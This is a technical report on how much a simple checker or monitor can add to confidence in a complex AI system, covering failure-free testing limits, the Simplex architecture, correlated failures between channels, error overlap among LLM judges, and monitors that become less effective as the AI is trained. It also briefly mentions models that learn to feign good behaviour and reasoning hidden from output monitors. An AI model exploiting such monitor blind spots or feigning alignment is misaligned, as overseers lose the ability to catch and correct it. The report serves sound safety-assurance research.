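# How much confidence a simple checker can add to trust in a complex AI system

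## Complex systems, simple checkers and the limits of testing

Engineers who cannot fully trust a complex system often add a simpler one that can stop it. Nuclear plants and aircraft have had such pairs for decades. Many designers now want the same arrangement for AI, in which a learned system does the work and a much smaller checker blocks or halts it when it is about to do harm. In this report, the complex, fallible system is the AI channel and the simpler one is the checker. In the older literature, which is mostly about ordinary software, they are "channel A" and "channel B".

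A good checker plainly helps, but it is hard to put a number on the benefit that a regulator could defend. That requires evidence about both the AI system and the checker, which are very different machines, and an account of how their failures are related. Much of the theory grew out of an argument over licensing one British nuclear reactor.

### The Sizewell B reactor

The Sizewell B nuclear plant in England has two protection systems that can "trip" the reactor, or shut it down into a safe state. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software because, besides tripping the reactor, it tests its own hardware and manages its redundant parts. The secondary system is hard-wired, much simpler, and doesn't depend on software. Either system can trip the reactor on its own. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, report that nobody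 thought it plausible to claim the primary system's software was free of faults. Its builders instead had to show that its probability of failing when needed was no more than 10⁻³, or one in a thousand.

That figure replaced a stricter one. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that the original requirement was 10⁻⁴, but experts from the nuclear industry could not agree that the evidence supported it. Reviewers then extensively examined the plant's safety case, the structured argument that a plant is safe enough to run. They found that 10⁻³ would do, partly because they could make a stronger claim for the secondary system. Regulators accepted the new figure based on the development process and extensive static analysis, which examines code without running it. Testers put the software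 through a large, statistically representative trial only after the plant had its licence, and the results supported 10⁻³ with high confidence.

The simple system therefore helped the safety argument as well as the plant, because it allowed the claim for the complex system to be ten times weaker. Bishop and colleagues found no clear answer to how confident the assessors were in the 10⁻³ figure, or how confident the regulator needed to be before giving approval.

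### What the numbers mean

A demand is an occasion on which the system must act correctly to avoid harm. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on a random demand from real use. A reactor meets some emergencies more often than others, and the pfd weights each by how often it occurs. Engineers call this pattern of frequencies the operational profile. The same software has a different pfd in a plant with a different profile.

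For a system that controls something continuously, such as an autopilot, failure rate per hour is a more natural measure than probability of failure on demand (pfd). Multiplying the pfd by the frequency of demands gives the failure rate. A protection system with a pfd of 10⁻³ and one demand a year fails about once in a thousand years, or roughly 10⁻⁷ times per hour. An AI agent with the same pfd and a thousand risky decisions a day fails about once a day.

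"Failure" here means that the AI system breaks one of the critical properties in the safety case, for example by giving a lethal dose. A clumsy answer does not count as a failure.

Bishop and colleagues argue that probability applies to software failures because nobody knows beforehand which inputs will trigger a failure or when they will arrive. They were answering some software experts who had objected that faults are systematic rather than random, since a program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time. The same uncertainty about inputs applies to a neural network, and a language model that samples its outputs at random adds a further source of chance.

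The Sizewell B reactor uses a one-out-of-two system, in which either channel can bring about the safe state alone. In a monitored architecture, one channel performs the whole task and the checker raises an alarm when it detects a violation of a safety property, which triggers a recovery. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of aircraft, where simple monitors sometimes check complex subsystems. Most proposals for AI are closer to the aircraft example than to the reactor, because the checker cannot do the AI's job.

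Another important distinction in this field is between uncertainty in the world (aleatory) and uncertainty about the world (epistemic), which Littlewood and Rushby explain with a coin. Nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin, however much they know about it, so that uncertainty is aleatory. With a real coin, there is also epistemic uncertainty about whether it is fair. Many tosses will reduce the doubt about fairness but won't make the next toss any more predictable. A pfd is like the coin's chance of heads in that it is a property of the system, which assessors know only imperfectly. When an assessor is "99% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻³", the 10⁻³ is a limit on the system's chance of failure, and the 99% is how confident the assessor is that the system meets it.

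### How far failure-free testing goes

The obvious way to learn a pfd is to test. Suppose the true pfd is p, and testers run n independent demands that follow the operational profile. The chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 10⁻³ or worse, a clean run would have a chance of at most 0.999ⁿ. To claim a pfd below 10⁻³ with 99% confidence, the testers need that chance to be 1% or less:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,603.

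If an assessor starts by treating every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the exponent is n + 1 instead of n, which gives 4,602 tests, the figure in Bishop and colleagues. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so the number of tests needed is roughly 4.6 divided by the pfd. Claiming a pfd ten times lower therefore takes about ten times as many tests.

| Claim, at 99% confidence | Demands without a single failure | Time at one test a minute |
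|---|---|---|
| pfd below 10⁻³ | about 4,600 | 3 days |
| pfd below 10⁻⁴ | about 46,000 | 32 days |
| pfd below 10⁻⁶ | about 4.6 million | 8.8 years |
| pfd below 10⁻⁹ | about 4.6 billion | 8,800 years |

For AI, the testing in the last column is more feasible than it looks, because software is easy to copy. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would get through 4.6 billion one-minute tests in under a year. The bigger problem is that the results depend on assumptions, two of which Bishop and colleagues name. The tests must present each kind of situation as often as it occurs in real use, and whoever or whatever judges the results must report a failure if and only if there was one.

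A representative test set and a judge that recognises every failure both get harder to achieve as the claim gets stronger. If one real demand in a million is of a type the test set lacks, and the system fails on every demand of that type, its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at least 10⁻⁶, and billions of clean tests will not reveal it. Testing also misses any type of failure that the judge cannot recognise.

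Recent work on testing AI makes the same assumptions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) requires test inputs to appear in proportion to their frequency in the field, and warns that established ways of reducing a test set give invalid results for AI without statistical information about the target environment. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instead concerns the chance of meeting a type of failure that testing has not yet found, but it also assumes independent inputs, a fixed deployment distribution and a function that can detect whether an output contains a failure. The assumption of a fixed distribution is hard to meet for a product whose users keep finding new uses for it.

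When a test fails and the developers fix the fault, they have a different system. A bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount, so the run of failure-free tests has to start again. An AI developer who retrains a model every few months has to restart it each time.

### The 1993 results

Two papers turned this arithmetic into a general result about ultra-low failure rates and are still cited for it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a typical aviation requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure with one unit, 114,000 years with ten, and 114 years with ten thousand.

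Fixing bugs as testing finds them does not make the aviation target practical to reach. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to under 0.001 as six bugs were removed. Extending that trend, they estimated that the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, and that finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. They allowed that testing can establish very low failure rates when inputs arrive rarely and each test is quick. A system with one input a month and a tenth of a second per test would need only 16 days of testing. A reactor trip system is closer to this case than a flight computer handling ten inputs a second, because demands on it are rare.

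Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same place through Bayesian reasoning, in which an assessor begins with a belief and updates it on evidence. Take an assessor with no useful prior belief, who has watched a system run for a time t₀ without failure. The probability that it survives a further time t is

t₀ / (t + t₀).

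When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running another thousand without failure. For an even chance of 10⁹ further hours without failure, the assessor must first observe 10⁹ such hours.

Strong prior beliefs would reduce the testing needed, but those beliefs must themselves be justified. Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who can test for 10³ hours and wants a median time to failure of 10⁶ hours. The assessor essentially has to believe that the system meets this target before testing starts. A developer's track record adds less than one might hope. After n successes in n projects, an assessor who began in ignorance should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes in ten projects still leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next will fail. Combining several such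 sources of evidence helps a little, but not by the orders of magnitude required.

Both papers concern what anyone can show before a system goes into service, and neither shows that ultra-reliable software cannot exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. They also consider the extreme targets reasonable, because even at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they said such requirements had directly prompted the paper. Testing can support 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ for a complex system, perhaps somewhat better where tests are cheap and realistic. A stronger claim needs another kind of evidence,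 and even then some assessors refuse to go below a fixed floor, or claim limit.

### Simplex

A checker is attractive because people can analyse a small enough system completely instead of sampling its behaviour. The best-known design based on this principle is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha presented in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". The work goes back at least to Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi's *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995).

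In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast, complicated one that they cannot verify. They run the fast one inside a small verified wrapper, which lets it rearrange the items but not add, alter or delete any. When the fast program finishes, the wrapper goes through the list once to check that it is in order. If the list is out of order, or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the system sorts correctly whatever the fast program does.

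This works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. Control problems are harder to check, since often nobody can say whether a given steering command is the right one. Sha's checker instead tests whether the command would leave the aircraft or machine in a state from which a simple, trusted controller could still recover. If it would not, the checker rejects the command; otherwise it accepts the complex controller's choice. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main controller should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747. Because an aircraft cannot shut down in mid-flight as a reactor can, the simple part of the system must do more than at Sizewell B. It must include a fallback that can fly the aircraft and a check that acts early enough to hand over control.

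The scheme allowed for learned components from early on. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on Sha's article, lists neural networks among the hard-to-verify technologies that the complex half may contain. The slides also report Sha's comparison of ways to split a fixed development budget. Three separately built versions with a majority vote nearly always did worse than one well-built version. Alternatives behind an acceptance test could do better, but that comparison assumed a perfect test, which Sha granted was not easy to achieve. Littlewood and Rushby drop this assumption. They give the checker a probability of being perfect and derive a simple product that bounds the pair's failure probability.

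In 2026 Simplex is a standard starting point for AI that controls physical systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adopts it because design-time evidence cannot guarantee that a system will meet only the behaviours its designers anticipated. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains the commercial appeal. If the safety case belongs to the gate and not to the AI behind it, developers can retrain or replace the AI without redoing the safety case. The same paper cautions that nobody had stated precisely when this holds, and that it fails under one widely used way of certifying such systems.

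### Safe AI, or safe use of AI

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have spent decades on the assurance of critical software, want this approach to be the default for AI. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) takes up a distinction from *Safe AI vs Safe Use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) between requiring that an AI be safe and requiring that people use it safely. Bloomfield and Rushby think the field has wrongly drifted towards the first. They argue that engineers can assure traditional software because they know how it works. Engineers do not know how a neural network works, so they should treat it as an untrusted black box and guard it from outside.

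Their earlier paper *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) criticises existing safety frameworks more bluntly. In the corporate and national frameworks they examined, assurance meant weak methods such as red teaming (trying to provoke bad behaviour), and mitigation meant adjusting the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. The 2025 paper goes further and calls the alignment of opaque models "intractable", but it is a two-page position paper and gives little support for such a strong claim.

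The rival view is that developers should seek assurance for the AI itself, and civil aviation is moving at least partly that way. *GURU* (2026) describes a multi-agent system for mission-critical engineering that itself uses Simplex. It cites guidance from the European and American aviation regulators and a joint industry standard in preparation. Under these documents, developers put learned components through a development lifecycle with independent verification. Winther and Fredriksen call making AI safe a valid and important quest.

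Some of the best arguments for the rival view come from Bloomfield and Rushby's own concessions. A guard for a self-driving car has to perceive the road, which is difficult without AI, so the guard may need a neural network of its own. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses this layer by having machine learning and safety components cooperate on perception. Guarding a general language model that does office work is harder still. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that correctness in that setting is not easy to specify or check. And some harms involve no malfunction, because the AI does exactly what a malicious user asked.

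Guarding an AI system from outside therefore looks strongest where someone can describe the unsafe states briefly and a sensor can detect them without AI. Sha's other example, a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine, fits well. The pump has to be safe however often they press the button. For a general-purpose assistant, there may be no simple checker, and then trust has to rest largely on the AI or on another AI watching it.

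Even with an excellent checker, someone still has to measure the AI channel's failure probability, because any calculation for the pair depends on it. Bloomfield and Rushby call internal improvements to models "welcome and necessary" but insufficient, and the 1993 results support them where the required failure rate is extremely low. While an AI remains a black box, nearly all the evidence about it comes from tests, and the lowest failure rates that tests can establish are several orders of magnitude higher than 10⁻⁹. To claim such a figure for the AI alone, a developer would have to explain why it works, because a long record of it working would not be enough.

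## Why the failure rates of two fallible systems cannot be multiplied

The failure probabilities of two systems can be multiplied only if their failures are independent, meaning that a failure of one makes a failure of the other neither more nor less likely. Tests can support a failure probability of around 10⁻³ per demand for a complex system. If failures are independent and harm occurs only when both systems fail, adding a second system of similar quality reduces the probability of harm to around one in a million per demand.

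A different multiplication always holds. Write A for the AI channel and B for the checker:

joint pfd = pfdA × P(B fails | A fails).

The last term is the probability that the checker fails on a demand, given that the AI channel has failed on it. To measure it, testers need demands on which the AI channel fails. They usually have only the checker's average failure rate, over all demands or over a test set that someone else wrote, and this average can be far lower than the probability they need.

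### Hard demands

In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee explained why separately written programs tend to fail together. They considered all the programs that competent teams might write to one specification. The difficulty of a demand x, written θ(x), is the fraction of those programs that would fail on it. Averaging θ over the operational profile gives the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a program picked at random.

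Now pick two programs, separately and at random. On one particular demand, the failure of the first reveals nothing about the second, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². Averaged over all demands, this is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

A variance is never negative, so the probability that two such programs fail together is, on average, at least the product of their probabilities of failure on demand (pfds). It is higher whenever some demands are harder than others. If program A fails on a demand, that demand was probably a hard one, so program B is more likely to fail on it too. This happens even if the two teams never met and their programs share no code.

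Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the result becomes

joint pfd = pfdA × pfdB + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive when demands that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other, and negative when they tend to be easy for the other. So two channels can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, consider it debatable whether anyone can achieve this in practice, and doubt that anyone could be certain of having achieved it for a particular pair.

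Suppose that 1% of demands are hard. Each channel fails on a tenth of the hard demands, separately from the other, and never fails on the rest. Then

pfdA = pfdB = 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³,

joint pfd = 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴.

The product of the two pfds is 10⁻⁶, which understates the joint pfd of 10⁻⁴ by a factor of 100. The covariance, 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, makes up nearly all of the joint pfd. The second channel cuts failures by a factor of ten instead of a thousand. If both channels failed on the same tenth of the hard demands, the joint pfd would be 10⁻³ and the second channel would prevent no failures. The channels would never fail together if each had its own hard demands, with no overlap.

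In the main example, the correlation between the two channels' failures is only about 0.1, which would count as weak in many fields. If two channels have the same pfd p and a failure correlation ρ, their joint pfd is p² + ρp(1 − p). When p is small, the second term dominates, so the joint pfd is close to ρp.

| Each channel's pfd | Joint pfd if independent | Joint pfd at a correlation of 0.1 | Ratio |
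|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² | 1.9 × 10⁻² | 2 |
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 11 |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 100 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 |

A correlation between failures that hardly matters when multiplying the failure rates of two mediocre systems makes the result badly wrong for two good ones. Such a correlation is also hard to rule out, because good systems produce few failures to estimate it from.

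### The Knight and Leveson experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment they published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to one specification, for a simplified missile-defence system that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million randomly generated inputs.

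Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence with very high confidence.

Littlewood and Rushby consider it unfair that some engineers took this as evidence against building systems from diverse channels. The same research showed that using several versions helped on average, sometimes considerably, although less than independence would have. The tenfold improvement in the worked example is also worth having. But an average over many pairs does not help an assessor who has to license one particular pair, which may be much better or much worse.

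### "Not worse than independence"

Engineers who know this may still want to multiply the failure rates. Littlewood and Povyakalo describe discussions with engineers who were helping to license a two-channel protection system with a required probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁶. The engineers claimed 10⁻⁴ for one channel and 10⁻² for the other. They believed both figures were so pessimistic that they would cover any modest dependence between the channels. Littlewood and Povyakalo objected that the engineers were using pessimism about the channels' failure rates to offset optimism about their independence, which is a quite different quantity, without quantifying either.

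They put the argument on a firmer footing by asking the assessor for one more number. Dependence between two channels can lie anywhere from never failing together to always failing together, and exact independence is a single point on that scale. It makes little sense to be 90% sure of a single point. An assessor could reasonably be 90% sure that the joint pfd is no greater than the product of the two pfds, which Littlewood and Povyakalo call "not worse than independence". Let d be the remaining doubt, here 10%. The joint pfd can never exceed the pfd of the better channel, so if A is the better one, the assessor's probability that the pair fails on the next demand is at most

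(1 − d) × pfdA × pfdB + d × pfdA.

With both channels at 10⁻³ and 10% doubt, the bound is about 10⁻⁴, and the doubt contributes 99% of it. The product of the engineers' figures is exactly the required 10⁻⁶, so any doubt puts the bound above the requirement, and 10% doubt raises the bound to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. To support their claim, the engineers need lower pfds for the channels or evidence from testing the two channels together.

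Testing the pair helps a lot. In the example with two channels at 10⁻³, after 2,000 demands without a joint failure the bound drops from 10⁻⁴ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the assessor's confidence in "not worse than independence" rises from 90% to over 96%. Littlewood and Povyakalo also run the calculation backwards, to find the greatest doubt an assessor can have at the outset and still claim 10⁻⁶ for the pair:

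| Demands without a joint failure | Channels at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ | Both channels at 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| 50,000 | 11.3% | 12.4% |
| 100,000 | 21.1% | 22.9% |

Making the second channel ten times more reliable barely changes the permitted doubt, whereas testing the pair ten times as much raises it about ninefold. Even 100,000 test demands is less than a tenth of the number an assessor would need to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ by testing alone. Partial confidence about dependence can therefore reduce the testing needed, if the assessor can justify that confidence.

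It is hard to estimate how likely two systems are to fail together more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Povyakalo found only one relevant data point, the Knight and Leveson programs. For 139 of 162 pairs, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the pair was "not worse than independent", which suggests about a 14% chance that a randomly chosen pair is worse than independent. This figure is probably too low, because a test can fail to reject a hypothesis simply because there are too few failures, and several of these programs never failed at all. Littlewood and Povyakalo also say that the exercise was not comparable to a real safety-critical system. They knew of no published data from real systems, partly because operators do not routinely record the occasions when one channel fails and the other works.

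They think their method is best used to challenge other people's claims. A regulator can tell an applicant how small the doubt would have to be for the claim to hold, and then ask what evidence supports so little doubt.

### Checkers that are themselves AI models

The two channels discussed so far are conventional programs, but many checkers for AI are learned models, because nothing simpler can do the job. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of checkers for machine-learned perception, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues warn that a checker's detection rate may vary from one kind of threat to another. One such threat is a dog crossing the road when the perception model's fixed list of object types doesn't include dogs. The checker's detection rate on the threats that defeat the AI matters more than its average rate.

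The usual learned checker for a language model is a second language model, often called an LLM judge, that reads the first one's output. Researchers have measured how much language models' errors overlap, mostly on multiple-choice questions, where errors are easy to count.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more. Pairs of more accurate models also had more errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture.

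These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not joint failure rates. But they matter for judging, because a judge that would have made the same mistake will mark it correct. When Kim and colleagues used a strong model's answers as the marking key, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider or family. These are the cases in which people hope a stronger model will catch a weaker one's mistakes.

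Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached similar conclusions with a different method. They measured how much more often two models agree than two independent models with the same accuracies would by chance. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. They then had nine judge models mark free-text answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the accuracy of the model being marked. A judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. Across 130 models, they also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

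That trend seems to have continued with the models of 2026. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. Three leading judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if the errors were independent. The errors of ten judges built from five smaller open models had a correlation of only 0.21, but by a standard statistical formula, their votes still carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

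In that study, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Google models, with average correlations of 0.42 and 0.40. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was just 0.07. The leading judges were wrong 11% of the time on average and the small ones 34%. By the covariance formula, two leading models from different companies would then err together about 5% of the time, and so would a leading model paired with a small one. The small model would therefore catch about as many of the leading model's errors as a second leading model would, but it would also raise many more false alarms.

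The highest correlation in this literature comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

A surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so some of this correlation comes from luck rather than shared blind spots. But the human figures include the same effect and are much lower.

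A checker does better when it works differently from the system it is paired with. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. One check was a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules, and the others were LLM judges. On 560 actions that should have been blocked, the rules missed 13.4% and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Multiplying these rates gives 1.4% missed by both, close to the actual 1.3%, or 7 actions. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, multiplying gives 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions.

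This is encouraging for simple checkers, but it doesn't justify multiplying the failure rates. The rules and judges did not pass the statistical test for independence that Yang had set in advance, mostly because there were too few joint misses to tell. Finding no correlation in 560 cases is weak evidence against the small correlations that matter at low failure rates. The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud computing, which they did not target. Nobody in the study was trying to evade the checks.

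Yang also found that improving the checker does not always improve the combination. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through, because they only covered cases that were already easy for the judges.

With three or more layers, even knowing every pairwise correlation exactly is not enough to determine how often all the layers fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that sets of models with identical error rates and pairwise correlations can still differ in how often they all fail together. Chen also ran 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%.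 The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a problem that defeats every model. But the proof does not depend on the data, and it means that a developer who stacks several checks has to measure how often they all fail together.

### Why models share errors

Some of the correlation may come from demands that are hard for both systems, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and some from shared training data and methods. A developer can try to reduce the second source by training the checker differently, but cannot make the demands easier.

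The evidence is mixed on how much item difficulty explains why models fail together. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each item was for the small models, the correlation between leading models barely changed on one dataset and fell slightly, from 0.42 to 0.38, on another. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Yang attributed between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on how difficulty and misses were counted, and concluded that the data could not determine the share. All three had to infer difficulty from other models' errors, and an item may be hard for small models for different reasons than for large ones.

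Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine shared causes of failure by argument instead of measurement. They take seven techniques for making AI systems safe and ask which of seven conditions could defeat each one. The three techniques that fit easily into current training (learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one) share almost all their weaknesses. All three could fail, for example, if a model learns early in training to feign good behaviour, or if judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.

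If developers train both the AI and its checker with these techniques, the same conditions could undermine both. Dung and Mai find more promise in combining debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, with methods that read and alter a model's internal representations. These approaches have mostly different weaknesses, though both depend on the model's good behaviour carrying over to new situations. Dung and Mai's analysis, which they describe as highly exploratory, lists possible failures without estimating how likely each one is. Researchers can use it to decide where to look for dependence, but not to estimate the covariance.

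Checkers that read a model's internal activity use different evidence from judges that read only its output. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that improving, evaluating and deploying these checkers has become more urgent.

The team is concerned that monitors that read only a model's output and written reasoning may catch less as models improve, even if the monitors themselves don't change, because more of the models' thinking won't appear in the text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

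### How training the AI can weaken its checker

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, produced this effect in a driving simulator. A neural network drove a car through a city. A separate safety monitor, which used no machine learning, scanned for obstacles with a laser sensor that the network did not use, and triggered emergency braking when a crash looked imminent.

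Terrosi and colleagues saved five versions of the driving network at successive stages of training. They ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, until the car crashed or reached its destination. If the car crashed, they replayed the run with the monitor, enabling its brakes for the last two seconds before the crash, to see whether it would have prevented the crash. The share of crashes the monitor prevented is its coverage, which is the same as its detection rate if detection includes stopping the car in time.

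The fifth version of the network was a clearly better driver than the second when each drove alone. With the monitor switched on, it crashed more often:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor, second → fifth version | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
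| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

Crashes with the monitor, averaged over the four traffic levels, rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. An assessor who measured coverage on the second version and assumed it still held for the fifth would have predicted 0.107, 39% too low.

Coverage is an average over the dangerous situations a particular driver gets into. As the network learned to avoid the situations the monitor handled well, those that remained were harder for it to handle. This alone would lower coverage without making the car less safe. Suppose a driver causes 80 hazards of a kind the monitor stops 90% of the time, and 20 of a kind it stops 20% of the time. Coverage is 76%, and 24 hazards end in a crash. If training removes 60 of the first kind, coverage drops to 55%, but only 18 hazards end in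 a crash.

A new driver can have fewer hazards overall and still make the car less safe, but only if it gets into more of the situations that the monitor cannot rescue. This happened between the second and fifth versions. Terrosi and colleagues suggest testing whether training the driver on the monitor's alerts would make the problem worse. It plausibly would, since such training targets the hazards that the monitor already catches.

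The numbers don't carry over to real cars. The simulated driver was still crashing every few kilometres at the end, and the setup could not show crashes that the monitor itself might cause by braking hard. The comparison also uses only two of five versions from a single course of training. The fifth version with the monitor was still safer than the first. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, not that it is common. But that is enough to defeat a safety argument that relies on measuring a checker once and reusing the figure after every update to the AI. The detection rate depends on both the checker and the AI, so it has to be measured again whenever either changes.

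To show with 95% confidence that a checker catches at least 99% of the AI channel's failures, testers need about 300 failures, and the checker must catch them all. An AI channel with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³ takes about 300,000 demands to produce that many. Testing the pair as a single system, to show a joint pfd below 10⁻⁵ with the same confidence, also takes about 300,000 demands without a failure. Measuring the two parts separately therefore takes about as many demands as testing them together, unless testers can find failures faster than real use produces them. They can reuse failures from earlier versions of the AI or write dangerous cases by hand, but the current version may fail in different ways.

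The two failure rates could be multiplied only if the checker had the same detection rate on every kind of failure. The clearest case is a perfect checker, which never fails in a critical way and so catches every failure in any version of the AI.

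## The bound that holds when the checker may be perfect

Nobody can be certain that a checker is perfect, but if it is simple enough, an assessor may be able to estimate how likely it is to be perfect. That probability is much easier to combine with the AI's failure rate than the checker's own failure rate is, because nobody has to measure how the two systems' failures overlap. Littlewood and Rushby proved that if the AI channel's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is pA and the probability that the checker is imperfect is pB, the pair fails on a random demand with probability at most pA × pB.

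The idea came from the assessment of the Sizewell B reactor. According to Littlewood's *The use of proof in diversity arguments* (2000), the reactor's whole protection system needed a pfd of 10⁻⁷. The assessors seem to have claimed 10⁻³ for the software system and 10⁻⁴ for the hard-wired one, reasoning that the second figure was cautious enough to offset any dependence between the two. Littlewood proposed treating the 10⁻⁴ as the probability that the hard-wired system contains any design fault. The product is still 10⁻⁷, but multiplying is easier to defend. Littlewood assumed the independence that multiplying requires, and Littlewood and Rushby later derived it.

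Littlewood also noted an apparent paradox. An engineer may believe that a system never fails, yet refuse to believe that it fails only once in a billion hours. The claim that it never fails rests on logic, because the system is simple and someone has proved properties of it. Claiming one failure in a billion hours concedes that the system has faults, and supporting that claim takes an impractical amount of evidence that the faults rarely cause failures.

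### What perfection means

A perfect checker never fails in a critical way, however long people use it. A critical failure here is a missed hazard, where the checker fails to act when it should. Littlewood and Rushby chose the word "perfection" over "correctness" because engineers judge correctness against detailed requirements, many of which go well beyond safety. A checker can be perfect even if it writes garbled log files or constantly raises false alarms. Because a checker that blocks everything misses no hazards, false alarms need a separate figure. Littlewood and Rushby also set aside hardware breakdowns, which engineers understand better than design faults and can add to the calculation.

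If a checker has missed even one hazard, it is imperfect, so pB is 1 and the bound is no better than the AI channel's own pfd. An LLM judge that misses a tenth of dangerous actions, as one did in Yang's tests, is plainly useful, but it doesn't improve this bound.

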